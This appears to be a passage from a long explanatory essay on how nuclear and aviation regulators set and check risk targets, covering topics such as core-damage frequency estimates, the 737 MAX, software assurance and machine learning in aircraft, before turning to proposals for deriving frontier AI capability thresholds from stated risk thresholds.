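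Siu and colleagues compared the ranges for core damage frequency from this study and from industry studies of the 1980s. In most, the 95th percentile was at least about ten times the 5th. The ranges typically cover only uncertainty about the inputs, not about whether the model has the right structure or leaves out some accidents.

The choice of model can matter as much as the inputs. Analysts studying earthquake risk at Surry used two sets of estimates of how often strong shaking occurs, one from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and one from EPRI. The mean core damage frequency from earthquakes alone was 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ a year with Livermore's estimates, above the NRC's target of 10⁻⁴, and 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ with EPRI's, a quarter of the target.

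A plant can also meet the target on average and still have some chance of missing it. In an example from Siu and colleagues, the estimated frequency has a 5th percentile of 10⁻⁶, a 95th percentile of 10⁻⁴ and a mean of 2.7 × 10⁻⁵. The mean is below the target of 10⁻⁴, but by the analysts' own estimate there is a 5 percent chance that the true frequency is above it.

Estimates also vary between plants. For 61 American reactors, mostly in studies from 2008 or later, owners reported core damage frequencies from about 4 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴, with a mean of about 5 × 10⁻⁵. Some of the variation reflects real differences in the plants' sites, equipment and operation, and some comes from the analysts. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the industry, pointed to Wolf Creek in Kansas and Callaway in Missouri, which were built as identical plants. Some events were rated 10 to 20 times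 more likely to lead to core damage in Callaway's study than in Wolf Creek's. The group blamed the NRC for not setting minimum standards for the calculations. Engineering societies have since published a standard, but it requires analysts only to describe uncertainties, not to quantify them.

### Core-damage accidents so far

After the Fukushima accident in 2011, critics of these studies complained that severe accidents had happened more often than the calculated frequencies implied, and that no study had predicted the sequence at Fukushima. To answer these complaints, NRC commissioner George Apostolakis started the project that led to Siu and colleagues' report.

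The simplest check divides the number of accidents by the years of operation, but the answer depends on which accidents and reactors the analyst counts. The report compiles several published counts and adds one for American plants:

| Reactors and accidents counted | Accidents | Reactor-years | Accidents per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| World power reactors, broadest count | 11 | 14,400 | 8 × 10⁻⁴ |
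| World power reactors, without doubtful cases | 6 | 15,400 | 4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| World power reactors, only the most severe accidents | 4 | 14,500 | 3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Boiling-water reactors with containments like Fukushima's or a related type | 3 | 1,900 | 2 × 10⁻³ |
| American water-cooled reactors | 1 | 3,840 | 3 × 10⁻⁴ |

The six accidents in the second row are Fermi 1 in Michigan, Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and three reactors at Fukushima. Their rate is about four times the NRC's target and eight times the mean rate that American reactor owners calculate.

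Siu and colleagues call such estimates "too coarse for formal regulatory decisionmaking purposes". A worldwide average combines reactors with different designs, sites and national rules. It also gives a reactor of 1970 the same weight as one of today, although owners have made many changes since, some of them because of the accidents in the count. On this view, the Chernobyl accident is poor evidence about a plant in Ohio, because no American plant shares Chernobyl's design. Siu and colleagues still see some value in comparing the record with the models, because a large gap should prompt analysts to re-examine their methods.

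The gap is large for the world and small for the United States. If every reactor had the American mean of 5 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year, 15,400 reactor-years would produce 0.8 accidents on average, and the chance of six or more would be about 1 in 7,000. One tsunami disabled all three Fukushima reactors, so it is unfair to count them separately, but the chance of four or more accidents is still about 1 in 125. American reactors alone would have 0.2 accidents on average in 3,840 years, and the chance of at least one is about 17 percent. Three Mile Island therefore does not refute the American estimates, though one accident in so few years can't confirm them.

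The objection to counting accidents at old and foreign designs is partly right. Chernobyl had no Western-style containment and could become unstable at low power. But the Fukushima reactors were of an American type. Every serious accident also leads to improvements, and if those improvements are always a reason to discard the accident, no accident can ever count against the calculated frequencies.

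The second complaint, about the missing sequence, concerns completeness. Siu and colleagues reply that a risk assessment does not predict which accident will happen next, any more than knowing the odds of two dice predicts the next throw. They accept that analysts can leave out a scenario nobody knew enough to include, and note that methods for some external hazards, such as tsunamis, are less developed than those for equipment failures.

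Analysts have had to add whole classes of accident before. In 1975 a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama disabled safety equipment, and that year's *Reactor Safety Study* analyzed the risk from it only cursorily. Analysts later developed detailed fire models. Around 1990 analysts found another gap, this time without an accident. A French study covered shutdowns, which most earlier studies had left out, and found that core damage could be about as frequent then as at full power.

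Omissions matter most when the calculated figure is very low. In the 1990 study, the NRC advised caution about core damage frequencies below 10⁻⁵ a year because of events that analysts had not considered. Designers of new reactors now report frequencies between 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶ a year. If causes missing from the model add 10⁻⁵ a year, a plant with a calculated frequency of 10⁻⁷ and one with 10⁻⁶ are almost equally likely to suffer core damage, and neither figure is a good estimate of the plant's total frequency.

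### The 737 MAX

The method's most serious recent failure in aviation involved a failure condition the manufacturer had already listed. The Boeing 737 MAX entered service in 2017 with MCAS, a function that pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal tail when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. Boeing classed an unwanted activation as major in normal flight and hazardous in extreme manoeuvres. These classes allow probabilities of up to 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁷ per flight hour, respectively. The ban on single failures covers only catastrophic conditions, so it did not apply to MCAS, which relied on one sensor at a time.

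The classification depended on how pilots would respond. Boeing assumed, in line with FAA guidance, that a crew would recognise the movement and counter it within about four seconds. In 2019 the US National Transportation Safety Board reported that Boeing had tested crews in a simulator by moving the tail, without simulating the false sensor reading that would cause the movement. A false reading also sets off a stall warning that shakes the control column, and alerts about airspeed and altitude, so airline crews had to deal with several symptoms at once, not only the movement. A US House committee reported in 2020 that one Boeing test pilot had needed more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had considered the result catastrophic.

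False readings are known to have triggered MCAS on three airline flights. On 28 October 2018 a Lion Air crew in Indonesia regained control. The next day the same aircraft crashed, killing 189 people. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines crash killed 157 people, and regulators grounded the model.

By then the fleet had made roughly half a million flights, or a little over a million flight hours. Two crashes in that time is a rate of between one and two per million hours, more than a thousand times the limit for a catastrophic condition. That is at least as high as the rate of serious accidents from all causes that the British used as their starting point in the 1960s.

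Three activations in a million hours would be a rate of about 3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, within the limit for a major condition, so the sensors may have been as reliable as Boeing's classification required. The error was in the severity classification, and it raised the permitted frequency by a factor of 10,000. The fault trees could not reveal this error, because the assumption about pilots had already set the target the trees had to meet.

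Congress responded in 2020 with a law on aircraft certification. To carry it out, the FAA emphasized clear documentation of failure modes and pilots' response times in its 2024 circular. Such documentation makes the assumption easier for a regulator to see and question, but a manufacturer still has to estimate how long a surprised crew will take to respond.

### Ranking weaknesses

Defenders of probabilistic risk assessment reply that it is better at ranking weaknesses than at predicting totals. The *Reactor Safety Study* showed that a small pipe break could contribute more to risk than the large break that designers had treated as the worst case. It also drew attention to human error and to failures with a shared cause. Later studies identified blackouts, fires and floods as important, and plant owners made changes without waiting for an accident.

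Comparing two versions of one plant is also more reliable than estimating either total, because many errors appear in both and cancel. Suppose a model puts a plant's core damage frequency at 4 × 10⁻⁵ a year, but the true figure is 8 × 10⁻⁵ because the analysts missed a cause. If a better valve lowers the calculated figure by 10⁻⁵, and the missing cause has nothing to do with the valve, then the valve lowers the true figure by the same amount. When an owner proposes a change, the NRC therefore looks at the calculated difference as well as the total, and treats an increase of less than 10⁻⁶ a year as small.

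Operating experience supports the lower levels of the models. NRC studies found that the component failure rates analysts had assumed were generally consistent with experience. Model estimates for whole safety systems were reasonably consistent with estimates from operating data for four of the five types compared, and there was too little data to judge the fifth. Early guesses about how often disturbances would occur were too high.

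But the ranking includes only the causes that analysts thought of. An owner whose model omits tsunamis might spend money on more reliable diesel generators in a basement that a tsunami would flood. Flooding disabled most of Fukushima's diesel generators.

A surrogate target also requires an accurate total, not just a ranking, because a regulator compares the total with 10⁻⁴. The cancer objective leaves reactors some room for error, since the worldwide rate of core damage, about 4 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, is just below the 5 × 10⁻⁴ that the objective allows on Surry's worst-case figure. Aircraft manufacturers have no comparable margin, because a catastrophic condition is by definition one that kills people.

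## What regulators do when a failure probability cannot be measured

A fault tree needs a failure rate for every part in it. Neither industry has a usable rate for software mistakes, deliberate attacks, or accidents nobody has thought of. For each of these, regulators impose a requirement that does not depend on a failure rate.

### Why testing cannot supply a number for software

Software doesn't wear out. If a program gives a wrong answer, somebody made a mistake in specifying or writing it. The program still seems to fail at random, because its inputs during a flight are unpredictable and only a few of them expose the mistake. So a failure rate for software is meaningful, but engineers can measure it directly only by running the program.

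In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to measure such a low failure rate by testing. They assumed a requirement of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights, which is ten times stricter than the FAA's figure. One copy of the system would run for an average of about 1.14 million years before failing. Ten thousand copies running at once would take about 114 years to produce one failure, which would give only a rough estimate of the rate. These systems are so expensive that tests can rarely use more than ten copies.

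Manufacturers fix the bugs they find during testing, though, so the failure rate falls as they work. Statisticians have built models that extend this trend to predict the reliability of the corrected program. Butler and Finelli applied one to an earlier experiment, in which a program's chance of failing on a given input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as programmers removed bugs. Each removal cut the chance by a factor of about four. A flight-control program that handles ten inputs a second would need a chance of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input, which the trend would reach after 23 bugs were removed. But the 23rd bug would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take 340,000 years. Across the six programs in the experiment, this time ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

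*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) describes the same pattern in a military-style command and control system. After 40 failures, the system had run for 22 times its estimated mean time to failure. After 130 failures, it had run for 70 times the estimate at that point, so each gain in reliability required proportionally more testing. Faults that cause frequent failures show up first, and those that remain rarely cause failures. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

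Programs that seldom have to act need less testing. Butler and Finelli calculated that, if each test takes a tenth of a second, a system with one input an hour would need 32 years of testing to meet their requirement, and one with a single input a day would need 1.3 years. A reactor's emergency shutdown system is more like these programs. Its target is a probability of failure per demand (each time the plant calls on it), and 30,000 simulated demands without a failure support a claim of 10⁻⁴ with 95 percent confidence. Littlewood and Strigini report that British nuclear guidance drafted in 1991 set 10⁻⁴ per demand as the lowest failure probability anyone could assume for safety-critical software. A plant that needs a lower probability must add another safeguard.

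### Other evidence about software

An assessor who knows nothing about a program except that it has run without failing for T hours can say little about its future. On the simplest assumptions, Littlewood and Strigini show, the chance that it runs for another t hours without failing is

T / (T + t)

After 1,000 hours without failure, the program has an even chance of running another 1,000 without failure and about a 1 in 1,000 chance of running another million. The assessor would have to watch it run for a billion hours without failure before expecting an even chance of another billion.

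The assessor could instead rely on the developer's record. If all n programs built with a method have succeeded, and the assessor started with no opinion of the method, the chance that the next one succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the chance is 11/12, so there is a 1 in 12 chance that the new program falls short. Littlewood and Strigini thought even this optimistic, because there is no accepted way to measure how similar two software projects are.

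Redundancy also helps less with software than with hardware. A manufacturer can have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. Experiments have found that this reduces failures, but by much less than it would if the versions failed independently, partly because some inputs are hard for every team. Suppose that 1 percent of inputs are hard, and that each of two versions fails on a random tenth of those and on no others. Each version then fails on 1 input in 1,000. If their failures were independent across all inputs, both would fail together on one input in a million. Instead, they fail together on 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 10,000, which is a hundred times as often.

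A mathematical proof can show, without statistics, that code matches its specification for every possible input. Since 1993 engineers have done this for some real programs, including seL4, a small operating-system core of several thousand lines. But a proof covers only the formal description of the product and its surroundings, so a program proved to match its specification will still behave wrongly if the specification is wrong.

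### Development assurance levels

Aviation regulators therefore decided not to assign probabilities to software errors. Under the FAA's 2024 circular, errors in requirements, design and implementation may cause failures "but are not considered to be failures". Its probability limits apply only to "statistically controllable" contributors, such as worn parts. According to the circular, estimates of the probability of crew or maintenance errors are "not currently considered feasible".

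The aviation industry's software standard, DO-178C (*Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification*), offers no guidance on predicting reliability because the available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed", as quoted in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*. The standard's 1985 predecessor had reached the same conclusion.

What the FAA asks for instead is development assurance, meaning planned work that gives adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected their errors. It applies where a system is too complex to test exhaustively. The work proceeds in steps:

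1. The manufacturer lists the ways in which each function can fail and classifies the effects, from no safety effect to catastrophic.
2. The worst effect to which an error in the software could contribute sets its development assurance level, from E up to A.
3. The level determines which of the standard's objectives the developer must meet, and which of them somebody other than the author must check.
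4. The developer writes requirements, breaks them down into detailed ones, and links each piece of code to the requirement it serves. Testers run the code against the requirements.
5. The testers then measure which parts of the code their tests exercised. Code that no test reached points to a missing test, a missing requirement, or code that should not be there.
6. The regulator, or specialists acting for it, reviews the records.

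| Level | Worst effect | Objectives | Objectives with an independent check | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 | Every statement and decision, and each condition's separate effect |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 | Every statement, and every outcome of each decision |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 | No set amount |
| E | None | 0 | 0 | Nothing |

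Suppose a program deploys a device if the aircraft is on the ground and the wheels are turning, or if the pilot presses a button. These three conditions have eight possible combinations. At level B, two tests are enough, one in which the device deploys and one in which it doesn't. Level A requires at least four tests, because the testers must show that each condition can change the outcome while the others stay fixed. A decision with ten conditions needs at least eleven tests at level A, whereas testing every combination would take 1,024.

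Redundancy can also lower the required level. SAE's ARP 4754, the aircraft-level standard, allows a manufacturer to protect against a catastrophic condition with two independent items developed to level B instead of one developed to level A. This resembles multiplying two small probabilities, but uses grades instead of numbers.

The later steps depend on the classification in the first. If it understates the severity of a failure, as Boeing's did for MCAS, the standard also requires less rigour of the software.

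### Does level A deliver one in a billion?

Nobody has shown that the stricter levels of DO-178C, the aviation software standard, reduce software failures in line with the probabilities permitted for hardware. Level A has only two more objectives than level B, although the permitted probability for hardware is a hundred times lower. Level A also requires more independent checking and harder tests, but no study has measured how much these reduce the failure rate. DO-178C doesn't assign a failure rate to any level. Some other industries do attach figures to grades of rigour. IEC 61508, the international standard for industrial control systems, associates its highest grade with between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour, but notes that testing can hardly demonstrate rates that low.

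Littlewood and Strigini objected that if the limit of 10⁻⁹ comes from an analysis of acceptable risk, it ought to cover all failures, including those caused by design mistakes. A fault tree that gives 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour counts only hardware failures. If software mistakes add 10⁻⁸ per hour, the true figure is more than ten times the limit, but the fault tree doesn't show this. In *Design for Validation*, Johnson and Butler quote a British official who conceded that his agency had certified the Airbus A320 without being able to establish "to a fully verifiable level" that its software had no errors.

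Defenders of the system say that no fatal airliner crash has been traced to software that failed to meet its requirements. Airliners fly tens of millions of hours a year. If those with software in critical controls have flown a billion hours in total, the 3/n rule puts the rate of such crashes below 3 × 10⁻⁹ per hour for all the software on an aircraft combined, well within the 10⁻⁷ allowed for all system failures.

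This is strong evidence about the fleet as a whole, but it leaves out mistakes in the requirements themselves, such as those for MCAS, which did what Boeing had specified. It is also an average over many programs, most of them old and corrected in service, so it is weaker evidence about a new program.

In a near miss in October 2008, a sensor unit on a Qantas A330 sent false readings to the flight-control computers. The software filtered out most errors of this kind but mishandled spikes that came 1.2 seconds apart, and it pushed the nose down twice, injuring more than 100 people. Australian investigators found no other such event in 28 million flight hours on the A330 and its sister type, the A340. That is a rate of about 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which is below the limit for a hazardous condition but 36 times the limit for a catastrophic one.

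The sociologist John Downer accepts the record but disputes what produced it. In *Rational Accidents* (2024) he argues that no test or calculation could have established such reliability in advance. In his account, manufacturers achieved it by changing their designs slowly, flying them in large numbers, and investigating every accident until they understood it. He thinks people wrongly credit certification calculations with reliability that came from decades of service. If he is right, an industry that copies the calculations without the slow change and the service experience should not expect the same results. The A320 is a partial counterexample, because it brought digital flight controls to airliners in 1988 in what looked like one large step, although Concorde had flown with electronic controls since 1969 and Airbus had tried out parts of the new system on earlier aircraft.

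Strigini and his colleague Andrey Povyakalo proposed a more formal way to combine the two kinds of evidence in 2013. They asked for confidence in a different claim, that the program contains no dangerous fault at all. Let p be the assessor's confidence in that claim before the program enters service. If the claim is false, the program fails at some unknown rate r. After T hours without a failure, the chance of a failure in the next t hours is

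(1 − p) × e^(−rT) × (1 − e^(−rt)) / (p + (1 − p) × e^(−rT))

A conservative assessor who doesn't know r uses whichever value makes the result largest. With p at 90 percent, the chance of a failure during the next T hours is at most 2.6 percent, compared with 50 percent for the assessor who knew nothing. Over the next 10T hours it is at most about 7 percent, and it never exceeds 10 percent however long the fleet flies.

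This makes the assessor's task difficult rather than impossible, because the figure to justify is 90 percent instead of one in a billion. On the earlier formula for a method's record, eight fault-free programs in a row would be enough, since 9/10 is 90 percent. However, service experience can show that no fault has appeared in those programs, but not that none exists. The 10 percent bound also has to cover every critical program on the aircraft, and ten programs at that level of confidence could together carry a much larger risk. The assessor still has to assume something without proof, though the assumption is smaller and easier to see.

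### Sabotage and the defined attacker

The NRC's 1986 statement excluded sabotage and the theft of nuclear material from its safety goals. The Commission wrote that "there is no basis on which to provide a measure of risk" for them, and said it would keep these risks at their current level, which it considered very low. The FAA's definition of an external event, which covers lightning, birds and cabin fires, also excludes sabotage.

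Past frequency is a poor guide to attacks, because attackers choose their moment and look for the weakest point. A diesel generator that fails once in 45 attempts doesn't fail more often when the feedwater pumps are under repair, but a saboteur might wait for those repairs before attacking.

The NRC therefore specifies an attacker, which it calls the design basis threat, and requires each plant to defeat it. The analysis treats the attack as certain, regardless of how likely it is. The published rule describes well-trained attackers who are willing to kill and die. They carry automatic weapons and explosives, may strike at several points at once, may use vehicle bombs on land or water, and may have help from an employee. The threat also includes a cyberattack. The number of attackers and the details of their equipment are secret.

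The plant's analysts then identify sets of equipment whose combined loss would damage the core, much as they would from a fault tree. The guards must stop the attackers from destroying any complete set, and the NRC tests whether they can by staging a mock assault at least once every three years. The test is pass-or-fail against one fixed opponent, so it does not provide a probability of harm to the public.

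The choice of attacker matters as much here as the choice of a number does elsewhere. The NRC added vehicle bombs in 1994, after the World Trade Center bombing and after a man drove his car through the gate at Three Mile Island. It strengthened the attacker again after the September 11 attacks. The NRC also limits the threat to what a private security force can reasonably be expected to defeat, and a separate rule says that plants do not have to defend against enemies of the United States, whom the government is supposed to stop.

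In 2006 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticised how the NRC had revised the threat. The staff had changed some features of the assumed attacker after hearing from the industry. The auditors said this created the appearance that the NRC had considered what plants could feasibly defend against and not only what terrorists might do. The core-damage target of 10⁻⁴ was similarly close to what plants already achieved, but analysts could later check it against the health objectives, and they have nothing similar for checking the assumed attacker.

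For attacks beyond the design basis threat, the NRC sometimes specifies the damage instead. Since 2009, designers of new reactors have had to assume that a large airliner hits the plant. They must show that, with little operator action, the core stays cool or the containment stays intact, and the used fuel stays safe.

### Accidents that nobody has listed

Regulators can define an attacker to plan against, but they can't define an accident that nobody has imagined, so they require protection that doesn't depend on the cause. This approach is called defence in depth. The IAEA's safety advisory group divided it into five levels in 1996: preventing faults, controlling them when they occur, handling the accidents the plant was designed for, limiting a severe accident, and protecting people off site. A plant needs provisions at every level, even if the earlier ones have a very low calculated probability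 of failure.

The most recent large example followed Fukushima. In 2012 the NRC ordered every American plant to be able to keep the core, the containment and the used fuel cool after losing all its mains power and its normal source of cooling water. Owners did not have to say what would cause the loss. Plants bought portable pumps and generators, stored them away from the equipment they would replace, and arranged to get more from shared depots. The NRC treated this ability as necessary for adequate protection, so owners could not avoid the requirement by showing that such a loss was improbable.

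Aviation's main equivalent is the fail-safe principle behind its ban on catastrophic single failures. The FAA lists techniques for surviving a failure, such as separating systems, limiting the damage a failure can do, and leaving margins for unforeseen conditions. It says that one technique alone is seldom adequate.

The Boeing 787's batteries show how this works when a calculation proves wrong. Boeing had estimated that a battery would give off smoke less than once in ten million flight hours. In January 2013 it happened twice within two weeks, when the fleet had flown fewer than 100,000 hours, a rate at least 200 times the estimate. Investigators had not found the root cause when the FAA let the aircraft fly again in April. Boeing had improved the battery and its charger, and had put the battery in a steel box that vented smoke and gas outside, which would protect the aircraft whatever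 went wrong inside the box.

In 1999 a group that included George Apostolakis, later an NRC commissioner, distinguished two views of how far defence-in-depth requirements should go. Structuralists hold that defence in depth belongs in the rules themselves and that designers must always ask what happens if a given barrier fails. Rationalists hold that it compensates for uncertainty, so analysts should first calculate the risk and then add barriers where their knowledge is weak.

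The structuralist view protects better against ignorance, but it sets no limit on protection, because a designer can always add another barrier. The rationalist view sets a limit, but it relies on analysts to know where their knowledge is weak, and they don't know about the accidents missing from their lists. American regulators combine the two views. They require a broad structure that includes a containment and an emergency plan, and they use calculations to help decide how much protection each part gets.

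Under either view, the barriers may not be independent. At Fukushima the earthquake cut off grid power, and the tsunami it caused then flooded most of the diesel generators and much of the equipment for managing a severe accident. Damage from both also hampered the evacuation. Defence in depth removes the need to estimate how likely an accident is, but someone still has to ask what could defeat several barriers at once.

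### Machine-learned parts in aircraft

Machine learning creates a new problem for development assurance. Engineers build a neural network by choosing a structure and adjusting thousands or millions of numbers until its answers fit a set of examples, rather than by writing the rules it follows. Nobody can link one of those numbers to a requirement. The coverage measure fails too, because a single input runs nearly every line of a typical network's code. A tester could satisfy the level A rule with a few images and learn almost nothing about how the network handles other images.

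Researchers can prove that some small neural networks behave as intended in certain situations. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford did this for networks designed to advise drones on avoiding collisions, each with 300 internal units. They also found inputs on which other networks in the set did not behave as intended. Such proofs are harder for networks that recognise runways or other aircraft in camera images, because those networks are far larger and it is hard to define "a runway" as a condition on pixels.

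The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) separates systems that finish learning before approval from systems that continue to learn in service. A manufacturer can produce most of the evidence for the first kind during design, as it does now. A system that keeps learning may come to differ from the one the regulator examined. The roadmap proposes starting with low-risk uses and extending approval as experience accumulates. Downer credits this gradual approach for aviation's safety record.

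EASA has gone into more detail. Its concept papers, the latest from 2024, replace the link between requirements and code with what the agency calls learning assurance. Developers must:

- define the conditions in which the system will operate, such as the weather, lighting and types of runway;
- show that their data are accurate and cover those conditions;
- keep the data for the final test apart from the data used in training;
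- estimate how well the network will perform on inputs it has not seen;
- verify that it still behaves the same way after conversion to run on the aircraft's computer;
- monitor it in service and give the crew enough explanation to use it properly.

Part of this approach relies on statistical testing again. If a network handles 3,000 independent test images without error, its error rate is below 1 in 1,000 with 95 percent confidence. Showing a rate below one in a million would take three million images. Images from the same landing are not independent, so even more are needed in practice. These error rates are useful for a part that has a backup, but they are far higher than 10⁻⁹.

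EASA limits the use of machine learning for this reason. In its concept papers, it expects not to accept machine-learned parts in items that need development assurance level A or B. It also rules out the usual option of lowering a part's level because another part backs it up. In practice, this keeps machine learning out of roles in which its errors alone could cause a catastrophic or hazardous condition. The papers cover systems that assist or work alongside a person. They exclude learning in service and leave systems that act without human oversight for later. EASA says it will reconsider the limit on assurance levels as experience grows.

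In November 2025 EASA published its first formal regulatory proposal on AI and took comments until February 2026. The proposal turns much of the concept papers into draft specifications and, like them, covers systems that assist or work with people. It is also meant to align aviation with the European Union's AI Act. EASA planned a second proposal to apply the general text to particular fields, such as aircraft design and air traffic control.

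SAE and its European counterpart EUROCAE have been writing a matching industry standard, ARP6983/ED-324, since 2019. It adds to the existing process for systems and software a development process for learned models, with its own requirements for data, training and verification. It initially covers models that engineers train on labelled examples and then freeze.

Freezing a model makes approval possible, but it prevents the manufacturer from simply retraining the model on each month's flights, which is one of the technology's attractions. The FAA already requires an assessment of how any change to a certified system affects its safety analysis, and this assessment may end in a brief statement that the old analysis still holds. That statement is hard to justify for a retrained network, because new training can change its response to inputs unrelated to the fault the engineers meant to fix.

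## Proposals to derive AI limits from a stated level of risk

EASA can keep machine learning out of an aircraft's most critical roles because the manufacturer decides what each part does. The developer of a general-purpose AI model has much less control over how it is used. Customers use the same model to write letters and to search software for security flaws, and a few may want help with a weapon. Developers therefore base their precautions on what the model can do, setting capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they commit to extra safeguards. One such threshold might be the ability to guide a beginner through making a pathogen.

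A capability threshold resembles a surrogate target because a developer can test for it without waiting for harm to the public. But a surrogate target also needs a top-level goal and a calculation that links it to that goal. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes a way to supply both.

### From a risk threshold to a capability threshold

Their top-level goal is a risk threshold, a limit on how likely and how severe a harm may be. For example, a rule might say that the chance of criminals using an AI system to cause a certain amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a certain number of percentage points. The steps from there to a capability threshold have rough counterparts in the NRC's method:

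| Step for AI | Nuclear counterpart |
|---|---|
| State a risk threshold | The health objectives: risks of death of 5 × 10⁻⁷ and 2 × 10⁻⁶ a year |
| Model the paths from a model's abilities to harm | Probabilistic risk assessment |
| Find the ability at which the modelled risk reaches the threshold | Dividing the objective by the conditional probability of death |
| Make that ability the capability threshold and attach safeguards to it | The targets of 10⁻⁴ for core damage and 10⁻⁵ for large early releases |

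The third step is harder for AI. The NRC staff could multiply the frequency of core damage by a single conditional probability from Surry, but an AI ability is not an event with a frequency. The harm that follows from it depends on how many people want to misuse it, whether they can get access to the model, which safeguards stop them, and how well society is prepared. The analyst therefore has to estimate the risk at many levels of ability, and again for each set of safeguards, to find the level of ability at which the risk crosses the threshold.

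Most companies that use risk thresholds compare them with a new risk estimate before each major decision. Koessler and colleagues describe American nuclear regulation as an exception, because the NRC uses its safety goals mainly to judge which general requirements plants should meet. They want risk thresholds to shape AI capability thresholds in a similar way.

The NRC adopted its core-damage target first and checked it against the health objectives years later. AI developers already have capability thresholds that nobody has checked in this way. They could estimate the risk at one of these thresholds and compare it with a stated limit. This would be easier than finding the right threshold from scratch, though it would still require a model of how the capability leads to harm.

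### What a risk threshold has to specify

The NRC had to decide whose risk its objectives covered and how far from the plant. Koessler and colleagues list similar choices for AI:

- **Which harms.** A threshold that covers fewer scenarios should be stricter, because it covers a smaller part of the total risk. The FAA once allowed 30 expected casualties per million rocket launches from each of three hazards, and later replaced these with a single limit of 100 per million for all three.
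- **Over what time.** A limit per year would fit a company's business cycle but could miss a weapon that takes several years to develop.
- **Where.** People anywhere in the world can use a model or suffer from its misuse, so there may be no equivalent of the ten-mile circle.
- **By what cause.** A regulator might count attacks by criminals who use the model, but not harm to workers whose jobs it replaces.

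Where AI adds to an existing danger, such as cyberattacks, they suggest limiting the increase in risk. The limit should be an absolute amount, because 5 percent more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5 percent more from shark attacks. It is unclear what baseline to use. If each company assumes that its competitors will soon release dangerous models, it can argue that its own model adds little, and all of them can use this argument to justify recklessness.

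Someone then has to choose the acceptable level of risk. Regulators have looked at the risks people accept in daily life, copied other industries, or weighed costs against benefits. Most seem to have copied other industries, but the limits they copy vary greatly. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable frequency of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹¹ a year, a factor of 100,000. Maritime regulators weighed benefits, which they measured by company revenue. For AI, this measure would miss much of the value of scientific advances, which may never appear in a developer's revenue.

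### The case for and against

The main argument for risk thresholds is that they limit harm directly, whereas a capability threshold may restrict a harmless ability or miss a dangerous one. Risk thresholds also let a company treat different dangers consistently. If it sets its thresholds for hacking and biology separately, it may unknowingly accept far more risk from one than from the other. Setting a limit in advance also makes it harder for the company to decide, once a model is ready to sell, that whatever risk it poses is acceptable.

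A regulator that sets such a limit also doesn't have to prescribe safeguards that may soon be out of date, because companies can find their own ways to meet the limit. But the regulator then has to check each company's estimates, and may have to make its own.

The main argument against these proposals is that nobody can yet estimate the risks reliably. There have been few incidents to learn from, and researchers have a poor understanding of why models fail. The relevant knowledge is also divided between companies, which know what their models can do and how people use them, and governments, which have intelligence about who might attack and where society is vulnerable.

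Risk thresholds also give companies a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest using outside assessors and splitting a risk into stages, each with its own assessor. For a biological attack, the stages might be having the idea, getting the materials, growing the agent, preparing it and releasing it. Using separate assessors makes it harder for one person to steer the result, but it does not remove a bias they all share. If five assessors each put the probability of their stage at half its true value, their combined estimate is 1/32 of the true probability.

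Some people also object that a general-purpose technology, such as electricity, has too many effects for its maker to be held responsible for them. Koessler and colleagues reply that regulators can specify which effects count, and that thresholds make most sense where a single event could do great harm and the developer serves users directly. Another objection is that choosing an acceptable risk requires difficult value judgements. Koessler and colleagues reply that companies already make these judgements implicitly whenever they release a model.

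They recommend that companies define risk thresholds and use them to help set capability thresholds, then base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. For now, risk estimates should only inform decisions. For example, a company whose estimate exceeds the risk threshold might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run more tests. As estimates improve, companies could rely on them more.

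This is sensible given how weak the estimates are, but it leaves companies a lot of room. A company could estimate that one of its capability thresholds allows too much risk and keep the threshold anyway, because the capability is very useful or because it has good reasons to distrust the estimate. The NRC's safety goals aren't binding either, but the NRC, not the plant's owner, decides how much weight they get. Koessler and colleagues accept that regulators are the most legitimate bodies to define risk thresholds.

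### Whether the comparison holds

In February 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute and the OECD brought AI developers together with people from the nuclear and aviation industries at the AI Action Summit in Paris. The OECD's account of the discussion, also called *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, has a section headed "Beware the analogy". Some participants objected that the most advanced AI systems are new and constantly changing, that there is little data on past incidents, and that the risks of general-purpose systems are hard to estimate. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it.

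The reply is right that the NRC needed no record of deaths from reactors to set its limits, but its argument about the calculation is weaker. By 1980, when the NRC's advisers proposed the first numbers, engineers already had failure data for pumps, valves and generators. Reactors also run for decades, so the staff could still use a 1990 study of Surry in 2007. AI developers replace their models every few months, and a study of one model may be of little help in assessing the next.

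*Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, similarly argues that aviation regulators could set a probability per flight hour because they had empirical data and well-understood failure modes. AI has neither, and the harm also depends on how people and institutions respond, which is difficult to model. The Forum concludes that capability thresholds are a workable compromise for now.

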